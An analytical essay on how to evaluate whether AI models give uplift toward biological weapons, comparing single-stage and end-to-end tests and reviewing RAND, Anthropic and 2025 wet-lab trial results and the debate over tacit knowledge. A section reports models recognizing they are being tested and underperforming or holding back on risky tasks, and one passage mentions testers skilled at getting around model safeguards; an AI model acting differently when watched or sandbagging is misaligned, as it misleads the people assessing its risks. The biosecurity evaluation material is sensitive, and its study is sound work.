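These tests are most useful when they show where something has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of virology and human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological ability. A test of a whole sequence might have shown the same overall level without showing that the model had improved on some parts and got worse on others.

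Speed is another advantage. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. No study with human participants could be finished that quickly, and OpenAI found in 2024 that such studies needed a considerable budget for payments, software and security. It is practical to run the cheap tests on every model and save the expensive ones for stages where the cheap tests show a jump in capability.

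Under some conditions, a poor result at one stage can also rule out a path. The chance of completing a path can't exceed the chance of passing any required stage after reaching it. If novices with the AI system still almost never get through a required stage C, no amount of help with A and B will get many of them to the end. Ho and Berg similarly consider low scores on question sets a good sign that a model adds little risk, but find high scores highly ambiguous.

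The argument holds only if the stage is necessary and has no substitute, such as a hired helper or other software. An AI system's failure at C also proves little if the attacker can do C unaided.

The test must also draw out the system's full ability. OpenAI's 2024 study did not fully do this, because GPT-4 had no browsing or other tools and about one in ten of the students' conversations contained a refusal. In April 2026, SecureBio could conclude little from GPT-5.5's results on one set of agent tasks because the model had refused so many of them. A safeguard may protect the public for as long as it works, but a low score caused by the safeguard does not measure the model's ability.

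If 30 people attempt a stage with the AI system and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 people, which is a very large study for a physical stage. Yet physical stages are the most likely to be necessary and to have no substitute. In biology, then, nobody has most of the results that could rule out a path, and the 2025 laboratory trial is one of the few attempts to get them.

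## Testing the whole sequence and choosing between the two kinds of test

In an end-to-end test, one person, team or AI agent carries its own work through several stages, so a poor result at one stage causes problems at the next. Nobody can lawfully run such a test on a complete path to mass physical harm, because the later stages would require making a weapon and using it on people. Developers often can't even check whether a design would work. For example, Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it could not empirically validate the biological designs the model had produced in testing.

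### What evaluators mean by "end-to-end"

Tests with this label fall into three kinds, and each leaves out part of the path.

| Kind of test | What participants do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate workflow | Carry out a harmless project that needs similar skills | Whatever is specific to the weapon, such as access to controlled materials |
| Plan graded on paper | Write a plan for the whole path, which experts then mark | All the physical work, and any proof that the plan would succeed |
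| Chain of computer tasks | Complete a series of linked tasks with software | Everything that happens away from the computer |

A test labelled "end-to-end" sometimes covers only a small part of the path. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns "end-to-end" design and deployment, but its "end-to-end score" on two automated virology tasks covers only planning for acquisition. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first and 0.91 on the second. Two earlier models had done slightly better on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, rather than to lower capability.

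### RAND's study of attack plans

The best-known test of whole plans is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three played attackers and spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had one of two AI models from 2023. Experts then scored how viable each plan was. Walsh counts 15 teams, but the main comparison used only 12, leaving out three with unusual mixes of skills.

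AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, gives the main figures. On a nine-point scale, plans from teams with an AI model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than plans from teams with only the internet (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

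The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, which implies a margin of error of roughly one point either way. The results are therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest handicap from AI.

The news site DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan. If every plan has a fatal flaw, a score for the whole plan may hardly change even when AI greatly improves one part of it. One of the extra teams, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, got the highest score. A single team's result is weak evidence, but it suggests that the ordinary teams may not have got the most out of the models. Mouton cautioned that later models might close the knowledge gap that these models could not.

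### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic has continued to test whole plans with newer models. For Mythos 5, five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of AI models. Anthropic reports that the teams found moderate to high uplift at most stages, but that reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift over the internet-only group, but that group was so small that one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result.

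The biological teams reported the most uplift for delivery and the least for acquisition and production. These ratings are useful because they break a long test down by stage, but the high rating for delivery may be unreliable because the teams had no way to test the delivery plans.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported ratings from expert red teamers on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

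Anthropic also uses a harmless surrogate. In the June version, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three pairs with a generalist beat every pair with a plant disease specialist, and Anthropic counted this among its strongest evidence that the model could replace scarce experts.

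But six pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five pairs, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although Anthropic notes that the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The two rounds suggest that specialists with the model are at most a little better than generalists with it. Every pair had the model, so the rounds don't show how large the gap would have been without it.

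The newest results come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic has enlarged the exercise to two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The average estimate in June was 72.5 days, but it was for the crop problem, so the three figures do not form a trend. Evaluators who want to compare generations of models need to keep at least one surrogate task unchanged.

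These trials were most informative about how mistakes spread. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes carried out plans containing flaws it had detected, and that it overlooked how errors compound over a long project. Anthropic also reported that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A test of a single stage would miss how mistakes spread because it starts from a correct input.

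### Models that recognize a test

An AI model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic looks for this in its automated audits of model behaviour by examining a model's internal states for signs that it thinks it is being tested and that this belief influenced a specific choice. Investigators found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company reports neither how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour nor in which direction. The complaint is fair, because an evaluator can't correct a result for an influence of unknown size and direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists as a limitation of the company's misalignment work that test awareness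 may be more common than it believes.

These audits cover general behaviour and do not measure how often models recognize a weapons test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the main worry is that a model will perform below its ability. Anthropic observed that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of risky biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

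Occasional refusals affect long tests more than short ones. If a model refuses or holds back on 2% of steps, independently of one another, a one-step test loses 2% of its runs. A 30-step run has a 45% chance of at least one lapse, which may be enough to end it. Evaluators should therefore record where each run stopped and whether the model refused.

Evaluators can also pair a task that looks dangerous with a harmless one of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the harmless task, it may be holding back on the other. Success on a harmless surrogate is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would fail, because the model might still refuse the real task.

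### Why the parts can pass while the whole fails

Research on harmless tasks shows more clearly how results for individual stages relate to results for a whole sequence. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analysing video from a type of experiment in which scientists stimulate fruit flies' neurons with light and film what the flies do. The analysis takes seven stages, from tracking the flies to testing whether the stimulation changed how they walk. The study tested four combinations of AI model and agent software on each stage separately, three times each. They passed some stages almost every time, but none ever passed the first, tracking the flies' bodies.

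Two of the four agents then attempted the whole analysis six times each. In half the runs they received instructions for every stage, and in the other half only a description of the data and the goal. All 12 runs failed at the final stage. The stage tests seemed to explain why, since an agent that cannot track the flies has no reliable data to analyse.

Horstmann and colleagues checked this explanation by putting correct tracking data into the six pipelines that agents had built from the full instructions. The final stage still failed in all six. When they supplied correct inputs from all the earlier stages, it passed in three. Tracking was therefore not the only obstacle, and an evaluator relying on the separate stage scores would have attributed too much of the failure to it.

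The agents also did worse at some stages when those stages were part of a longer job. Both agents usually succeeded at locating 21 points on each fly's body when that was the only task. In the full analysis, they succeeded in only one of six runs, even though the researchers scored this stage independently of earlier results. The agents took shortcuts they had not taken before, and nearly half of the model files they submitted for two stages broke the required format. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to lapses of attention over a long task. Testing a stage in isolation can therefore overestimate how well an agent will do at that stage in a real project, even if its inputs are perfect.

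The study tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are now several releases old, so its failure rates are dated. Swapping in correct inputs is still a good way to find where a newer agent fails.

The hardest section of AstaBench, a larger set of research tasks, gives agents projects in AI and language processing that typically need 10 to 15 steps. The best agents in the original tests completed up to about 70% of the steps but only 3% of the projects. This gap is mostly arithmetic, because an agent must complete every step to complete a project. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, report that their system met 82.1% of the requirements and fully completed 4 of 40 projects (10%).

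The projects have 12.7 requirements on average. If the requirements were independent, a 70% success rate on each would give a completion rate of about 1%, and an 82.1% rate would give about 8%. Both are close to the observed figures. At 95% per requirement, the completion rate would be about 52%. A fairly small improvement in the average step can therefore greatly increase the number of completed sequences, so a low completion rate today is only weak evidence that the next model's rate will also be low.

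The 3% and 10% figures also depend on what counts as required. Many of the items that Li and colleagues' system missed were repeated runs and extra comparisons, which good research needs but are not always necessary to get something working. An attacker doesn't need to satisfy a scientific reviewer, so in a test of a path to harm, evaluators should count a run as complete if it gets through every stage an attacker would need, and score the quality of the work separately.

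### Checkpoints and supplied inputs

A checkpoint is a recorded intermediate result inside a longer test. It lets evaluators see where a run failed without breaking the sequence into separate tests.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from computer security. To test whether an AI agent could retain information, the task required it to find a piece of information, do several other things, and then use the information again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs. Checkpoints showed that it had found the information in only six runs and succeeded in five of those. The other nine runs failed before it had anything to remember, so they don't show that its memory is poor.

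Shao and colleagues then tested their explanation for the early failures by giving the model either a hint about the suspected obstacle or a message of the same length with no useful content. They included the empty message because any interruption might change what an agent does. In 87 matched pairs of runs, the model found the information 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% with the empty message. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a bottleneck found in one model is still the bottleneck in its successor.

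Even with checkpoints, few runs may reach the later stages. Shao and colleagues first tried giving help near the end of the task, but they learned very little because both runs got that far in only two of five pairs.

Suppose 40 people start a path with stages A, B and C. Twenty complete A, eight of those complete B, and two of those complete C. The success rate at C is 25%, but only eight people attempt it, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%.

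The evaluator can fix this by recording each failure and then giving the participant a correct output for the failed stage, so that everyone attempts every stage. The success rate for the whole path still counts only the two people who completed it unaided, but the evaluator now has 40 attempts at C instead of eight. The results for the 32 people who needed help to reach C should be reported in a separate row. These people are probably less skilled than the other eight, as in the earlier example of the mixed group, so pooling the two groups would give a misleading success rate for C.

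An evaluator can also randomly select some of the people who completed stage B and replace their work with a better version before they start stage C. If these people do better at C than those who keep their own work, part of the difficulty at C comes from weak results at earlier stages. Otherwise, the difficulty probably lies in C itself. In a test related to mass harm, the supplied work has to come from a harmless surrogate, which limits the stages where evaluators can use this method.

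### Reading the two results together

An evaluator should work out what completion rate the stage results predict before deciding that they disagree with an end-to-end test. Three stages with an 80% success rate each predict a completion rate of only 51%, so an end-to-end result of 50% is consistent with them. The table assumes that the evaluator has chosen a pass mark for each test in advance, with this calculation in mind.

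| Stage tests | End-to-end test | What this supports | What else could explain it | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | This kind of actor can complete the tested part of the path with AI | The surrogate is easier than the real work, or the actor could do it without AI | The stages left out, and a comparison group without AI |
| Pass | Fail | Errors build up, or performance drops over a long task | Time ran out, the model refused, or supplied inputs hid a difficulty | The same sequence with checkpoints and supplied inputs |
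| Fail | Pass | The failed stage has another route | The stage test was too hard, or the sequence left that stage out | How the successful runs got past the stage |
| Fail | Fail | AI does not yet enable this actor to complete the path | Refusals, poor prompting, a model that held back, or too few runs | The failed stage with the best available setup, then later stages with supplied inputs |

When a model passes the stage tests but fails the whole sequence, how long that failure can serve as a safety margin depends on its cause. Better software around the model could fix formatting errors or lost instructions within weeks. Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could also reduce some of the weaknesses that testers found in Mythos 5 over long sessions. A lack of practical skill would probably take longer to overcome.

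Evaluators should worry most when a stage test ends in failure but a later test of the whole sequence succeeds, because the threat model may be wrong. Someone has reached the end without doing the stage the way the evaluator expected. If the run was valid, the stage needs an OR gate to include the alternative route, and earlier reassurance based on that stage no longer holds.

If both tests fail, it is still worth supplying the missing input and testing the later stages. Suppose an AI system fails at stage B but does well at C when given a good input. A future model that improves only at B could then complete the path, and evaluators would know to watch for that improvement.

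### When each kind of test is the better buy

The choice between an end-to-end trial and a test of a single stage depends largely on whether AI is likely to help at one stage or at many. If a path has three stages with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, 2% of people complete it. An AI system that doubles the chance of success at the last stage to 0.2 raises the total to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual significance level, an end-to-end trial would need about 1,100 people in each group. A test of the last stage alone would need about 200 in each group, and each person would do only that stage.

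Suppose all three stages start at 0.5 and AI raises each of them to 0.6. The chance of completing the path rises from 12.5% to 21.6%. An end-to-end trial would need about 260 people per group to detect this increase, while an isolated test of any one stage would need about 380. Testing all three stages separately would take more than 1,100 people per group in total. Small gains at several stages multiply into a larger gain for the whole path, so in this case the end-to-end trial needs fewer people and is also more realistic.

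Isolated tests are the better choice when the threat model identifies one required stage as the bottleneck, when few people would reach that stage on their own, or when a developer needs an answer within days. An end-to-end test is better when the model already does well on most of the separate stages, when AI probably helps a little everywhere, or when the main doubt is whether users will notice and correct mistakes. If the two methods require similar resources, an end-to-end test with checkpoints is usually preferable because it provides some information about each stage as well as the overall result.

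Costs vary greatly, however. Li and colleagues ran their 40 research projects for about $15 and ten hours each, so a developer can afford to run chains of computer tasks on every new model. Trials with expert teams take much more organizing, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping them is a sensible way to save money, but it can let "risk creep" go unnoticed. Given the Mythos 5.2 results, Mowshowitz also doubts that the current methods will give advance warning of a sudden change.

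One solution is to compare each model with the last model that went through a full trial, rather than with its immediate predecessor, and to repeat the trial once the stage scores have risen by a preset amount. Physical trials are the hardest to repeat because they need laboratories, supervisors and weeks of participants' time.

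## What the 2025 laboratory trial showed at each stage

The largest public test of novices at a laboratory bench took place between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks. About half of the participants had help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were brief or had ten or fewer participants.

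One of the trial's co-authors explains why it was run in an essay for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3 had just outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether novices could use the model's knowledge to do work they otherwise couldn't.

### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to one with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked.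 Staff taught them safety and the basics of using AI but gave no technical instruction, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

The trial had five types of task: a basic handling skill, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a sample. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which models the laboratory part of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three.

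The trial was closer to a set of isolated stage tests that the same people took than to an end-to-end test. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks separate and supplied most of the inputs, so a participant who assembled DNA badly did not have to use it in the next task. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and everything an attacker would have to do after production.

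### The results for each task

Hong and colleagues publish most of the task results as differences and ratios between the groups, from which the counts below follow.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet alone (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic handling skill | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
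| Measuring a sample | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and slightly worse on the core sequence, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. This comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks.

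Assembling DNA held the AI group back. Fourteen of its members produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other two core tasks. In the internet group, nine members produced the virus, and five of them completed the other two tasks.

The table also gives a real example of why separate scores cannot simply be multiplied. Multiplying the three core success rates gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group. Both figures are far below the true completion rates, and the internet group's true rate was the higher of the two. The gap arises partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Allowing for that rule raises the products to 2.2% and 2.8%, which are still too low, probably because some people were better at every stage, as in the earlier example of the mixed group.

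### Why nine completions cannot settle the question

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

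*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends heavily on how many people succeed. Five people in the internet group completed the sequence, so the AI group would have needed 13 completions for the trial's test to find a significant improvement. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, the AI group would have averaged only about ten completions, and the trial would usually have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36% if AI doubled the odds of completing the sequence, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, and at 73% if AI tripled the odds.

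The researchers had planned for a much better chance of detecting a difference between the groups. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, which would have given them 90% power with about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted lower rates, but still 12% and 27%. The internet group did roughly as well as assumed at growing cells. Its shortfall came from assembling DNA, where 18% succeeded compared with an assumed 58.5%, and from producing virus, where 12% succeeded compared with an assumed 42%.

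More participants would have helped, but a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. A longer trial might be a better use of the money if it gave more people time to finish.

### What the pooled estimate adds

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between people and uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all.

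This is the most informative number from the trial, but it deserves less weight than the result of a planned test because the team devised the analysis after seeing the results. The upper limit is perhaps more useful than the central estimate because it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for these novices using mid-2025 models, though not for more practised users or better models.

The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives an estimated uplift of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across three required stages would instead give an uplift of 2.9. The AI group's poor performance at assembling DNA probably explains some of the difference.

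### Further along, but not more often to the end

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group reached each step except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports this for 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, probably because it covers only the core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

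The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than the raw count implies. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a given group would have about a one in 180,000 chance of leading at 21 or more. However, a group in which more people start a task tends to stay ahead at later steps, so the evidence is closer to four comparisons than 22, and the same people took part in all four. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

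Getting further matters if attackers have more than eight weeks, because people who have reached a late step may eventually finish. But when more people reach the later steps, those steps can look harder than they are. In the DNA task, 22 people in the AI group and 18 in the internet group reached an intermediate milestone. Of these, 12 in the AI group (55%) and 14 in the internet group (78%) completed the task. AI may have helped less skilled people reach the milestone, and with so few people the gap could easily be chance, so the lower completion rate doesn't show that AI hindered the final steps.

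Participants found the AI models less useful than the models' benchmark scores might suggest. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

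### The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND

The low success rate at assembling DNA could mean that novices lacked manual skill or that they were working from bad plans. In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the planning step, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection and decide how to combine them. One would expect an AI model to help most with this step because it needs no manual work. (The paper's lead author is not the Rodriguez behind Google DeepMind's cost-based method.)

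Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original records listed 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, which made planning look easy. Only 12 people completed the task. If all 56 had a sound plan, most of them must have failed at the hands-on work.

But many of the 56 had requested other items along with the correct ones, so their requests did not show whether they knew which to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong combination, including the four already recorded as failing. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method, leaving 29 whose plan could have worked.

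| | Original records | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Passed the planning step | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 21% | Up to 41% |
| Largest possible gain from perfect planning | 1.07 times | 2.1 times |
| Largest possible gain from perfect hands-on work | 4.7 times | 2.4 times |

The last two rows apply the 1/p rule to the counts. In the original records, the hands-on step is clearly the bottleneck, and perfect planning advice would have raised successes only from 12 to about 13. After recoding, the two steps are almost equally hard, and perfect planning might have produced as many as 25 successes. The recoding matters a lot for forecasting because a better AI model can correct a bad plan much more easily than it can improve someone's manual skill.

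### How far to trust the recoded figures

The 29 people with workable plans are not a random sample of the 60. They may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so better at the hands-on work too. If so, people handed a correct plan would succeed less than 41% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those with the wrong plan would have failed anyway, so they say the rate "could be as high as" 41%. Even without this problem, 12 successes in 29 attempts give a 95% interval of about 24% to 61%.

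Relying on the last attempt may also exaggerate the effect. Participants could try more than once, so someone might have started with the right materials, failed through clumsiness, and then switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would count that person's result as a planning failure. Classifying every attempt would show how often this happened.

The reanalysis also does not measure uplift, because the recoded figures cover only the AI group. Recoding the internet group's results in the same way would show whether AI improved people's plans or made them worse. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave incorrect answers in this task, and that the AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at a similar rate.

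These doubts affect the size of the correction more than its direction. At least some of the failures that the original records attributed to bench work began with the plan. The checkpoint was too loose because people could pass it without having what they needed for the next step, and could then fail even if they worked flawlessly. Evaluators can catch this in advance by asking whether such a failure is possible.

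A checkpoint can also be too strict. In the virus production task, ten people in the AI group passed the intermediate milestone, but 14 completed the task, so treating the milestone as a required stage would have counted some successful participants as failures. The milestone and the final result used different measurements, and the researchers lowered the pass mark for the final result after the trial, before they knew who had used AI.

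### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones did not, including recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which matters because novices often do not know what to ask. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the models in the trial gave less help than a current model could have.

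This makes the trial's results for the planning step out of date. It does not show how many novices would now complete the task. Novices would still have to ask, recognize a good answer and carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI on written tasks often scored well below the same models working alone. But if better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and the 41% rate had held for them, about a third of the AI group would have completed the DNA task instead of 16%.

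No comparable trial with 2026 models has yet appeared, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe such studies as future work. The 2025 trial was already becoming outdated before publication. Participants received GPT-5 only in August, and the paper came out the following February, six months after the last session.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise from the internet group's 6.6%, but it could easily miss a doubling of that figure again.

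## The disagreement over what holds attackers back

Biosecurity experts disagree about what stops attackers now. Some think would-be attackers mainly lack information. Others think they lack practical skill and a working team, or materials, or the organization and desire to carry out an attack. The experts would therefore disagree about how much danger AI added even if a larger trial found that it doubled novices' success in the laboratory. Evaluators end up favouring one of these views when they choose which stages to test.

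### Information

Brent and McKelvey make the strongest case that a lack of information holds attackers back. They argue that people can put most of the know-how behind a difficult technical project into words, so AI models can pass it on. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb, and earlier efforts to write down how virologists work. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

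Models have improved greatly since then. Zhang and colleagues, who tested novices on written and computer tasks, wrote that a general-purpose model can now supply the expertise that was "previously a natural barrier" to hazardous experiments.

But accurate guidance only helps someone who can follow it, and Brent and McKelvey's dialogues did not test whether a novice could. The Norwegian case is also weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker is known because he succeeded, and one success doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. He also worked with chemicals, which behave more predictably than living organisms.

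In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) set out the sceptical reply when there was very little evidence. They listed four studies in which people used AI models to plan or research an attack. One had no comparison group using only the internet, and none of the other three clearly showed a statistically significant benefit from AI. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four, so the studies were not fully independent. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

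That conclusion is now out of date, but their main objection has held up better. They argued that information is usually an early stage, and that nobody had shown that better information leads to success at later stages. The 2025 laboratory trial was too imprecise to settle the question, but its reanalysis traced many of the failures to bad plans, which gives some support to the view that a lack of information holds attackers back.

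### Tacit knowledge and teamwork

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has argued for years that the main barrier to biological weapons is knowledge that people cannot write down. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet weapon that scientists designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The second site received detailed instructions and samples but could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside its staff. Even then, adapting the process to local conditions took another three years.

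She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Personal knowledge comes from years of practice, and people may not be aware that they have it. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, is more than its members know separately, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organizations also have work habits that help or hinder learning. On this view, an attacker needs all of these at every stage and has to make the stages fit together. A beginner using an AI model cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect written advice does not supply tacit knowledge.

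She bases much of this on interviews with former weapons scientists, which she discusses in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Former American scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. She asked one Russian scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists reacted the same way.

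This is a good reason to use staged threat models, though the method may have led the scientists to overestimate how hard an attack would be. Someone who lists obstacles one at a time will think of many reasons an attack could fail, and may give less thought to the other ways an attacker could get past each stage.

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several colleagues published a direct reply from SecureBio, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. They put learning to carry out a whole procedure in order, or to recognize common failures, at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented at years. They accept that expert judgement is a real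 barrier for novices but argue that some of it is unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. They therefore consider inexperience a poor basis for a security strategy.

One side points out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of these students had teachers, which an attacker working in secret might not have. The 2025 trial, which offered no technical instruction, partly supports each side, because novices found growing cells much easier than assembling DNA.

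The two sides also disagree about teams. Jia and colleagues suggest that communal knowledge can, in principle, consist of the same skills and judgement that individuals have, but Ouagrham-Gormley denies this. If she is right, testing people one at a time will miss part of what holds attackers back.

The historical programmes are an uncertain guide to how long an attacker would need. Governments wanted weapons their armed forces could depend on, so the Soviet and American figures may overstate the time needed by an attacker with lower standards. But those programmes had leading scientists and state money, which a small group would lack.

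Ouagrham-Gormley adds that since the 1980s people have repeatedly predicted that a new technology, such as DNA synthesis or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would make expertise unnecessary. This history is a fair reason to ask for evidence that AI will do so, but a less persuasive reason to predict that it won't, because none of the earlier tools could answer a beginner's questions.

### Materials and the controls on them

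Hardly anyone disputes that materials are a major barrier to nuclear weapons, but whether the same is true of biological weapons is more controversial. Peppin and colleagues describe access to equipment and materials as a formidable obstacle, alongside specialist training. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts have applied to biology a way of thinking that suits nuclear weapons. She doubts that access is what holds attackers back, because much of the equipment and material in biology has ordinary civilian uses.

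She also argues that possessing equipment can be a misleading sign of capability. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market, and outsiders assumed that the country could soon make fuel for a bomb. According to her, the equipment was still in its delivery crates when it came to light, because some parts were missing and nobody in Libya knew how to make them or use the rest.

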